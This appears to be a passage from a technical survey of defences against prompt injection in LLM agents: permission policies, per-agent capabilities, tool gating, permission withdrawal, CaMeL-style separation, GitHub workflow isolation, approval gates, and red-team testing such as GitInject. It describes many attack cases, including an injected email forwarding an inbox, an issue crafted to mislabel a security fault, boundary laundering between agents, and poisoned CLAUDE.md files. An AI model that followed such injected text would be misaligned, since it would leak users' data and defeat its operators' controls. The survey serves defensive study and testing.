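4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model that updates the policy, it proposes adding the tool that sends email.

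Before any change takes effect, a solver compares the old and new policies, much as AWS's engine does. If the new policy allows no call that the old one refused, Progent applies it automatically, as in step 3. The changes in steps 2 and 4 add permissions, so they need approval. The operator can send them to a person or choose a fixed answer. Refusing every addition would stop the harmless task at step 2, while accepting every addition would allow the attack at step 4.

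*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile tool results could make Progent's updates loosen the policy. The approval step prevents this from happening silently. But both additions in the example come from emails, and the person approving them has to notice how they differ.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed about as useful as before. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that GPT-4o-mini completed 64% of tasks under Progent and 69% under the competing defence.

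Most of the delay in such a system probably comes from the model that writes the policy. In Shavit's similar system, writing a plan took a median of 3.6 seconds per task, and checking a call against it took about six millionths of a second. Progent's updates add more model calls during the run.

### Authority fixed before the agent reads anything

An operator can avoid these approvals if nothing the agent reads can widen its permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which applies this principle to coding agents. CapScope is part of the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) and stores each agent's permissions outside the model's input.

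Each permission combines a kind of effect (read, write or execute) with a condition that the call's arguments must meet, such as "the file is inside the source folder". In an example from Bouras and colleagues, a developer asks for a fix to failing login tests. A main agent plans the work, one sub-agent runs the tests, and another edits the code.

Minting creates the permissions before any agent opens a file. A separate model call receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as D, the ceiling on the agents' permissions. Here D allows the agents to read the project, write in its source folder, and run the test program and a type checker.

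When the main agent hands work to a sub-agent, it requests a set of permissions, C′. The harness then derives the set that the sub-agent actually gets:

C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ≼ c for some c in D}

The expression c′ ≼ c means that both permissions concern the same kind of effect and c allows every argument c′ allows. The harness drops every requested permission that exceeds the ceiling. The sub-agent that runs the tests can read the test files and run the test program, but can't write anything. As with macaroons, authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next, but here the harness keeps the record and the agents hold no token.

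The harness checks each call against the permissions of the agent that made it. Suppose the test output contains a hostile request to replace a key in an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would allow that edit, because the repair requires writing in the source folder. CapScope blocks it because the agent that read the hostile output has no write permission.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They placed hostile text in five kinds of material, including a README file and the test output, and ran each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash.

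| Arrangement | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacker asked for ordinary project operations. Most of CapScope's improvement came from giving the agents different permissions. The attack texts were strong but didn't adapt to CapScope, and an operator can learn little about long or unusual jobs from five small repairs.

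CapScope runs took more than twice as long on average as runs with unrestricted agents, partly because five reached the 15-minute limit. Agents also tended to keep trying after a refusal. The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those it did so repeatedly.

The permissions were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. Two of the seven unsuccessful repairs failed because the prediction had left out permission to write source code, and the researchers had turned off the option to ask the user for it. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be broader than its subtask needs, or hostile text can influence how the main agent describes the subtask and therefore which permissions it requests. In both cases, the attacker still can't get any permission outside the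 ceiling.

CapScope also can't control what a permitted command does once it starts, so the test program still needs a sandbox.

### Showing only the tools for the current step

A refused agent may waste time on repeated attempts. Risk-aware causal gating instead keeps a tool out of the agent's menu until a step needs it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it establishes, its cost, and its risk. A tool with medium or high risk also has a list of authorisation facts, such as "the user has confirmed the recipient". The software knows the goal and the facts established so far, and it does the following before each step:

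1. Find the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score.
2. Take the tools in that sequence that could run now.
3. Remove any tool of medium or high risk whose authorisation facts are missing.
4. If no tool remains, show a low-risk one that can establish a missing fact, such as a request for confirmation. If there isn't one, stop and ask for help.

The score of a sequence is:

score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk

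Risk counts as 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid a risk. If every call adds 1 to the score before risk is counted and λ is 2, a single high-risk call scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses any low-risk route of up to eight calls over it.

Iyer and Babu tested this on their own benchmark, RiskGate, which includes 80 tasks where a dangerous tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. They tried three wordings of the attack per task on seven models, including Claude Opus 4. The attacker's high-risk call went through in 25% of trials when a filter chose tools by usefulness alone, and in none with gating. With gating, all seven models still completed every task that legitimately needed a high-risk tool, but they used about 17% more tokens per task (2,456 instead of 2,101).

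The figure was 25% for all seven models because the filter showed them the dangerous tool in 20 of the 80 tasks. The researchers also forced the models to choose a tool where the service allowed it, so the models had little room to refuse. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the models' judgement from this test. It does confirm that an agent can't call a tool that isn't available, however the attack is worded, even if the attack is adaptive.

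An adaptive attacker would try to set the authorisation facts through injected text, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if this is possible. In RiskGate, the tool that reads an email can also establish that the user has approved a deletion. They treat this tool as trusted because they assume the fact comes from verified data or the user's own action, never from the message text. An operator would have to ensure this for every such tool. The service must also reject calls to hidden tools, since a model can guess a tool's name or reuse one from an earlier step.

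A simpler filter can provide much of this protection. AgentDojo includes one in which a model picks the relevant tools once, from the task description, before the agent starts. In Shavit's analysis of 76 tasks, it reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, while task completion rose from 67.1% to 69.7%. It can't withhold a tool that a later step of the same task needs, whereas AgenTRIM's filter works step by step. But it doesn't require anyone to describe every tool's facts and risks.

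MiniScope chooses a minimal set of OAuth permissions rather than a minimal set of tools. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope orders permissions by which ones contain others. It then uses an integer program, which finds the combination of yes-or-no choices with the lowest total score, to choose between permissions that this ordering doesn't rank.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose one permission allows every kind of change to issues in one repository, and another allows only label changes but in all repositories. Either is enough for the labelling task, and neither contains the other. The set MiniScope selects then depends on the weights assigned to each permission, so the operator should check that those weights reflect the harm an attacker could do with each one.

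### Withdrawing a permission when its reason ends

An agent can keep a permission for far longer than it needs even when each call is checked correctly. *CreepScope* (2026) treats the correctness of these checks and the length of time a permission is held as different properties. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO to withdraw temporary permissions from coding agents during a task.

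An operator first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may do from the start, what it may request later, which events end each temporary permission, and what it may never do. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the agent has to add a time limit to one file and carry the change through to a second. Initially, it can edit only the first file and its tests, and run those tests. It may request permission to edit the second file, which ends when the tests pass. The contract forbids all network access.

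When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO compares the request with the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that use and that stage of the task. The agent must present the handle with each call. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and refuses any later attempt to use it. The agent's claim that it has finished or needs more time has no effect, because PORTICO relies only on events that an attacker can't fake by writing text, such as a test run that PORTICO started itself.

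Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. Santos-Grueiro also tested both on six scripted cases in which a compromised agent tried to write a file, change the version history or contact an outside server. PORTICO stopped all six, and the other version stopped none.

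These results mostly confirm that the software does what its designer intended, because the attempts followed scripts and didn't adapt to PORTICO, and in the larger tests the same contract both set the rules and defined what counted as a violation. The completion rates are more useful. On tasks that often needed extra permissions, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) under a fixed list of permitted tools. Without the option to request permissions, completion was only 21%. In a follow-up on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early and gave the agent no way to get it back.

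Withdrawing a permission protects only against hostile text that the agent reads afterward. An operator can therefore have the agent finish any sensitive changes, then withdraw the permission before the agent reads untrusted text.

### One request under the four mechanisms

Suppose the maintenance agent finds three new issues, numbered 210 to 212. Issue 212 reports a serious security fault. An attacker who wants that fault to go unnoticed wrote issue 210, which contains an injection meant to make the agent post a private file in a comment and label issue 212 as a "question", because the maintainers answer questions last. The table shows what each mechanism could do if the operator set it up well for this task.

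| Mechanism | What the agent may do | Posting the private file | Labelling 212 as a "question" | After the last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | List and read new issues, and set approved labels on them | Refuses it, and any new rule that would allow it needs approval | Allows it | The rules stay in force until the run ends |
| Authority fixed at the start | One sub-agent reads issues, and another only sets labels | Refuses it, since neither sub-agent can read code or comment | Allows it if the reader passes on the attacker's choice | The permissions last until the session ends |
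| Tools shown by step | Reading tools first, then the label tool | Never shows a tool for files or comments | Allows it once the label tool is visible | Shows no tools, because the agent has reached the goal |
| Temporary permissions | Read issues, and request permission to label them | Refuses it, since the contract doesn't include it | Allows it while the permission lasts | Withdraws the permission to label |

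All four protect the private file, but all four also allow the label, because setting that label on that issue is the kind of call the task requires. The injection can also make the agent leave the security fault out of its summary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* similarly criticizes Progent for checking tool calls but not addressing attacks on the text an agent writes.

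CapScope would need one change for this task. Its minting step reads the project's file names, and the obvious equivalent here would be the issue titles. Strangers write those titles, so the model that predicts the permissions should receive only the maintainer's request, the repository name and the list of labels.

### When the policy is wrong

The main objection is that the rules may be no more reliable than the agent, particularly when a language model writes them. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request can be ambiguous about which permissions it implies, and that someone who manipulates the request can get more permissions than the user intended.

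Shavit measured how often model-written rules are wrong. In his system, before the agent has read anything, a model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a plan of the permitted tools, some of their arguments, and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan and allows it, blocks it, or flags it for review. The plans covered 91.5% of the calls in runs without an attack, but about 15% of those runs needed at least one tool that the plan had left out.

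He then varied how much of the plan the software enforced. Some versions exempted tools that only read the user's own data, on the grounds that leaking data also requires a way to send it out. The attack figures below count only attacks that changed something or contacted the outside world.

| What the software enforced | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
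| Permitted tools, with reading exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Permitted tools and arguments, with reading exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order, with reading exempt | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order, with no exemption | 2.0% | 31.1% |

Enforcing the order of steps isn't worthwhile here, because it blocks many more harmless tasks and adds only about two percentage points of protection. Limits on arguments look better, although they raised flags in about another 17% of harmless tasks, which a person or another system then has to review. The exemption for reading tools shouldn't include the web fetcher. Exempting it raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, because the address it requests can carry data out.

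To reduce flags, Shavit had a second model review the flagged calls without seeing tool results, which might contain hostile text. The second model released about a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the more than 220 harmful ones, and took about 3.6 seconds per call. An attacker can still influence the call arguments this model reads, and Shavit didn't test attacks written to persuade it.

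All these percentages come from replaying old logs. The replay assumes that a blocked agent gives up, so it overstates protection against an agent that finds another route. It also counts a blocked task as a failure, although a live agent might find a permitted way to finish.

The objection that model-written rules are often wrong is correct, but most of the measured errors made the rules too narrow, which blocks some of the agent's work but doesn't weaken security. Even when the rules are too broad, the agent has at most its standing permissions. For a routine task like labelling issues, a person can write the rules once and test them, without a model. When an operator works out the most an agent can do, they can count rules as a limit if the rules were fixed before the agent read untrusted text and someone has checked them, but not if a model may later widen them without a person's approval.

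A correct policy can still permit a harmful call, as with the label on issue 212. AuthGraph, a system by Wang and colleagues, checks where a value came from as well as whether the tool is permitted. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains an attacker's flight code. A rule that permits flight bookings would allow the agent to book that flight. AuthGraph blocks the booking because it requires the flight code to appear in the results of the flight search. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini it completed 69%, compared with 48% for CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

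AuthGraph wouldn't protect issue 212, because its rules specify which tool a value must come from. The same tool reads all three issues, so a label suggested in issue 210 would come from a permitted source. Wang and colleagues also exclude cases where the attacker controls the proper source, which is normal for an agent that reads strangers' issues.

The operator can handle this by giving each issue its own run. The run for issue 212 starts with a fresh input, reads only that issue and has permission to label only that issue, so nothing in issue 210 can reach it. Ordinary software then joins the three summaries, so no model reads them all. The author of issue 210 can still cause a wrong label and a misleading summary, but only for issue 210.

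## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Giving each issue its own run works for labelling because no run needs private data. Other tasks combine a stranger's text, private records and an action. Suppose a supplier emails the wholesaler from the earlier example to ask when it will pay an invoice. To answer, an agent has to read the email, look up the payment in private records and send a reply. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a person would have to supervise that agent.

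The wholesaler can also divide the work between one part that reads the email but can't act and another that acts without ever seeing the email.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models with ordinary software between them. The privileged model takes instructions from trusted people and plans the tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software, which he calls the controller, runs the tools and stores their results. It would handle the supplier's question like this:

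1. The controller tells the privileged model that an email has arrived and gives it the wholesaler's instructions for payment questions, but not the email.
2. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores the text under the name VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the invoice number in VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
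4. The privileged model asks for the payment date of invoice VAR2. The controller inserts the number, calls the payment system and stores the date as VAR3.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to send the supplier a sentence containing VAR2 and VAR3. The controller fills in the values and sends it.

The model that plans the tool calls never reads the email. It passes the invoice number by reference, without seeing the value, so an injection in the email can change that number but can't add a tool call.

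Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only picks from a fixed set of categories, such as "payment question" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. The attacker can then choose between branches already in the plan, but can't create a new one.

The attacker still controls the values. A supplier could enter a competitor's invoice number, so the controller has to check that the invoice belongs to the supplier who asked. Free text is harder to check. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy notes into a reply. The plan then sends that reply, even though the privileged model intended every tool call in the run.

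Some tasks don't fit the pattern. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to tasks where the untrusted text specifies the steps, such as a request to carry out the to-do list in an email. The privileged model can't plan those steps without reading the list. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

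### What CaMeL adds

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also checks the values. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the interpreter keeps a record for every value of where it came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). If the program computes z from x and y, then:

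sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a different address, and the message would go to the wrong person even though the plan is correct. A policy that accepts recipients only from a trusted source, such as the company's address book, would refuse the call.

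The same records prevent the leak of the notes. Suppose both the supplier and the staff may read the email, but only the staff may read the notes. Only the staff may then read a reply computed from both, so the policy blocks sending it to the supplier. A sandbox can't make this distinction. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible email.

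The records can miss information that a value carries indirectly. Suppose the plan sets the reply to "no delay" and changes it to "delayed" only if the private notes mention a dispute. If the notes don't mention one, the program skips the change, and the interpreter may not record that the reply depends on the notes. The supplier then learns from the reply that there is no dispute on file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL's strict mode also records the conditions a value depends on, but the interpreter can still miss some of them when the program skips a branch. Such a leak reveals one yes-or-no answer per run. Many businesses can tolerate that, but not if the answer is whether a company plans a merger.

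### Results and cost

In Debenedetti and colleagues' own test, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models and on multi-agent systems in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They divided the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four sub-agents, added a main agent to direct them, and ran 949 attack scenarios on each of five models. They set no policies on data, so the test measures only the separation of planning from reading.

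| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from two older models that were easy to mislead. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength. Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this test.

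Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a tool returns an unexpected result, the agent can only follow branches it wrote in advance, whereas an ordinary agent could make another call. The model also needs the exact format of each tool's output beforehand, so someone has to add this to the tool descriptions.

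That loss would probably affect a general office assistant every day. But answering the wholesaler's payment questions takes the same few steps each time, so a person could write and test the program once, and the model would not have to plan anything.

### When one agent instructs another

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack with a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email a copy to an outside address.

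The main agent and the database agent followed their plans exactly. But the main agent put the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats instructions as trusted. That model read the injection and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The invented organisation has the same weakness, because the sorting agent's work orders carry a stranger's words to the coding agent.

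The remedy gives each call between agents two channels. One holds the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other holds named values, which the receiving agent's privileged model can use but not read. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average. The remedy works for agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent. Agents that share a message queue or a memory would need similar rules everywhere they exchange text.

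### Two simpler patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action. The dual-model pattern is one, CaMeL is the paper's example of another, and two others take less work to build.

In plan-then-execute, a single model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. An injection in a calendar invitation can't add a recipient or another call, but it can still rewrite the body of the email, so the boss may receive a message from a trusted employee with a false request to approve a payment.

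The plan has to fix each tool's arguments as well as the choice of tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns only a short answer in a fixed format. Suppose an assistant must collect this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and answers "yes" if it is an invoice, and a final step gathers the "yes" files. An attacker can get a hostile file included but can't use it to change how the assistant treats any other file. The accounts department may then receive a fake invoice, which the attacker could also have sent directly. This protection fails if a model with tools reads the collected files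 in the final step.

A fixed format would also help the sorting agent and the coding agent. For software agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model turn outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The sorting agent could send the coding agent a form with a file name from the repository, a line number and one of ten fault types. The coding agent would lose the reporter's explanation of what went wrong and have to find more of the faults itself.

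### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case, separates whole jobs instead of models. GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. An agent that sorts issues would run as follows:

1. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, that holds none of its access keys. A gateway in another container holds the credentials for its tools, and a proxy holds the key for the model.
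2. The agent can read from GitHub but not write to it. A firewall lets it contact only the domains on the workflow's list.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or set a label, it records a request in a file.
4. After the agent has stopped, ordinary software checks the requests. It accepts only the kinds of change the workflow's author declared, limits their number, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.
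5. Another model, without write access, looks for leaked secrets and hostile code in the requests.
6. A separate job, with permission for that kind of change only, carries out the requests that remain.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, even a fully compromised agent "cannot directly modify repository state". It can still do so indirectly, because the job in step 6 posts any comment by the agent that passes the checks. The most the agent can do therefore includes posting the declared number of comments in the attacker's words. The fixed checks in step 4 reduce that maximum, but the model in step 5 doesn't, because it reads text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

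GitHub also warns that the model's proxy may not distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. Injected code could therefore use the model at the operator's expense without access to the key.

### Filtering by the author's standing

The same product can hide text from the agent according to who wrote it, which GitHub calls integrity filtering. The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and software removes everything below it before the agent reads GitHub's answer. GitHub Next defines five levels:

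| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Merged | Accepted pull requests and the code on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers without any history |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked |

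GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review code and "approved" for those that update documentation. It suggests "unapproved" for agents that sort issues, which keeps out newcomers but also hides their bug reports. An attacker can probably get past this level by first contributing a harmless fix.

Maintainers can quickly let through a single item, such as a stranger's issue, by raising it to "approved" with a label or an emoji reaction. GitHub Next doesn't say whether the approval lapses if the stranger edits the issue afterwards, so an operator should test this. The agent also shouldn't be able to set the approval label itself.

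Text from trusted bots also counts as approved, and GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes its own Copilot. If such a bot summarises a stranger's issue in a comment, the comment may pass through the filter and reach other agents as approved text, which would be another case of boundary laundering.

### Settings that left a path open in 2026

GitHub's default configuration is fairly strict, but teams can loosen it, and some of the looser settings restore the dangers that the separation removes.

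| Choice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A token that covers private repositories, together with public comments | The agent can publish private code, as in GitLost |
| A low minimum level for authors | Strangers' text reaches the agent |
| Pull requests accepted from all forks | Anyone can start the workflow with a changed copy of the project |
| Custom steps or direct write permissions | Changes can bypass the checks on staged requests |
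| A long list of permitted domains | The agent can send data to any of them that accepts uploads |

A fork is a copy of a repository that any user can make. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that workflows started by pull requests ignore forks by default, but a single wildcard in the settings allows them all. GitHub also advises reviewing custom steps and integrations separately.

Author filtering doesn't fix the first choice in the table. GitHub's software records which private repository a piece of data came from, much as CaMeL records sources. But GitHub Next says the software does not yet use these records to block a leak to another repository, so the operator still has to limit what the token can access.

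### What people do at an approval gate

An approval gate requires a person to approve the agent's action before it happens. It is the last separation available when software can't decide whether an action is right, such as a reply to an angry customer. Willison predicted in 2023 that approval gates would work badly because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He had no data then, but Anthropic has since published some for Claude Code.

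In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Because users accept nearly everything they are asked about, they have little reason to read the next prompt closely. The approval rate doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed, though. If one prompt in 1,000 is hostile, a user who refuses 70 of them has an approval rate of 93% whether or not the hostile prompt is among the 70.

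Many users also stop answering prompts. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to catch mistakes in code, but interrupting an agent after it has sent out a password is too late.

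One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands that couldn't do much harm no longer needed approval.

The operator must choose carefully which actions to exempt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating an email as safe because its recipient works at the same company. Limiting the exemption to colleagues would prevent a leak to outsiders, but an attacker could still have the agent ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

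### What the approver must see

The approver can catch only what the screen shows, and a steered agent will describe a hostile action as a routine one. Ordinary software should therefore build the request from the tool call itself. It should show:

- the exact action, with the recipient, the object and the amount;
- the complete text or change, with every link written out and invisible characters made visible;
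- the source of each important value, and any difference from the operator's own records;
- whether anyone can undo the action.

For a payment, the screen might show that the account number came from an email and differs from the one on file. CaMeL's records could supply that information, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this kind of tracking could make human checks more effective. The approval should apply only to the call shown on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the text afterwards, the software has to request approval again.

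A reviewer can miss an attack even when the display is complete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds a line of code that needs a hostile package, instead of downloading the package itself. The developer sees an ordinary line of code, then installs the package when the program fails to run. Long emails are similarly hard to check through a voice assistant. A clerk can spot a changed account number, but few reviewers would reliably find one hostile line among 900. When working out the most an agent can do, an operator should therefore count a gate as a limit only for actions that a person could recognise as wrong from the display.

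The agent also mustn't be able to skip the gate. With CaMeL, the plan is a program, so software can check it before it runs. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks them all against a set of rules. One rule requires the incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path lacks that approval, CaMeLoT rejects the plan before any tool runs and shows the planning model the faulty path so that it can try again. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

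### One design before and after separation

The wholesaler could answer payment questions with a single agent that reads the mailbox, looks up any payment, and sends email to any address. Or it could use the divided system, in which a controller accepts only digits as an invoice number, looks up only the invoices of the supplier who asked, and replies only to the address on file.

| | One agent with every tool | Divided system |
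|---|---|---|
| What a hostile email can steer | Every tool call | The invoice number |
| Payment records within reach | Those of all 400 suppliers | Those of the supplier who asked |
| Possible recipients | Anyone | That supplier's address on file |
| Text of the reply | Anything | One fixed sentence with a number and a date |
| Worst result | A stranger receives all the payment records | A supplier receives the date for the wrong one of its own invoices |

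If an attacker forges a supplier's address, the real supplier gets an email it didn't ask for. A daily limit restricts how many of these are sent. The controller now holds all the authority, so a bug in it could be serious. But it is a short program that a reviewer can read and test, and an email can't give it new instructions.

The divided system can't answer a supplier who asks why a payment was too low. A quarantined model could draft a reply from the email and that supplier's payment record, with no access to the staff's internal notes, for a clerk to approve. If 85 of each day's 100 emails only ask for a date, the clerk has 15 drafts to read instead of 100.

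## Checking the analysis and keeping it current

The safety of the wholesaler's divided system depends on the analysis being correct. The payment account may have rights that nobody listed, or the controller may accept more than digits as an invoice number. Either mistake makes the calculated maximum too low. Two tests can find some of these mistakes before an attacker does.

### Using the credentials without the model

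In the first test, a person or script, rather than the model, takes every credential the agent could reach and tries each action that the analysis rules out.

Suppose the sorting agent's workflow has only the automatic GITHUB_TOKEN, with permission to write issues. The agent never holds this token. A separate job uses it to post one comment and set one label on the issue that started the run. The test could include these attempts:

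| Attempt | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in one of the organisation's private repositories | Refused | The agent might be able to publish private code |
| Push a commit to the project | Refused | An attacker might be able to change the code |
| Open an issue in an unrelated public repository | Unknown | If GitHub accepts it, the token can post outside the project |
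| Close a different issue in the same repository | Accepted | The token is narrower than the analysis assumed |
| Set a label that normally starts another workflow | Label accepted, no workflow starts | The chain continues into that workflow |
| Contact an outside address from the agent's environment | Refused | The agent has another outlet |

For this token, the third attempt would answer the question that Haulos's experiment left open. The fourth is a reminder that only the separate job's code protects the other issues, so the agent must never get the token.

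The tester should obtain the token the way the workflow does and use it from the same machine, because some grants depend on the network address or the time. Tests of deleting or overwriting should use dummy data. As a control, the tester should repeat each refused request with an administrator's credential and confirm that it succeeds. GitHub returns "not found" both for a private repository the token can't read and for a misspelt name, so without the control a typing error looks like a refusal. Timeouts and rate-limit errors don't count as refusals.

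If a forbidden action succeeds, the calculated maximum was wrong. A refusal means only that this credential can't perform this action on this object under the current settings. The test can't cover a credential that nobody found, so it should include a search for keys from inside the agent's environment.

### Planting harmless instructions

The second test uses the whole system, including the model. From an account with no rights in the project, a maintainer files an issue that asks the agent to include a made-up word in its comment. If the word appears, strangers can steer the agent. The maintainer can then plant similar requests in the other material the agent reads, such as project files or stored notes.

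Using a different word in each place also lets the maintainer check the map of the chain by searching every agent's recorded input for these words. If a word from the issue appears in the coding agent's input, the two are connected, whether or not either model obeyed.

If the model ignores a malicious request during a test, the controls behind the model go untested. To test them, the operator can temporarily replace the model with a short script that makes the calls an attacker would want. This shows whether the policy engine, the proxy and the permissions stop those calls without the model's help.

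### GitInject

Jafar Isbarov and colleagues ran planted-instruction tests with real attacks, on repositories they owned, in *GitInject*, which first appeared in June 2026. For each run, their software does the following:

1. It creates a temporary public repository and adds a real workflow with its secrets.
2. It places the attack in a pull request, an issue or a file.
3. It triggers the workflow on GitHub and waits for it to finish.
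4. It checks what happened to the repository, then deletes it.

Where success meant that a reviewing agent overlooked a planted flaw, another model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict.

The tests covered five workflows built on the coding agents Cline, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Eleven named attacks produced 23 test cases, 15 of which succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

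The attacks' success depended heavily on where the text arrived. Six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every attack in a pull request or issue, apart from one that only ran up costs. But seven of the nine followed both attacks that arrived in a configuration file. Coding agents load configuration files such as CLAUDE.md as instructions from the project's owner. When the workflow copies an outsider's proposed change onto its machine, it also copies the outsider's version of that file, before anyone has accepted the change. An operator who lists only the pull request's description as untrusted would miss this source.

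The platform also mattered. With the same coding agent, a request to reveal a token, placed in a pull request's description, failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face.

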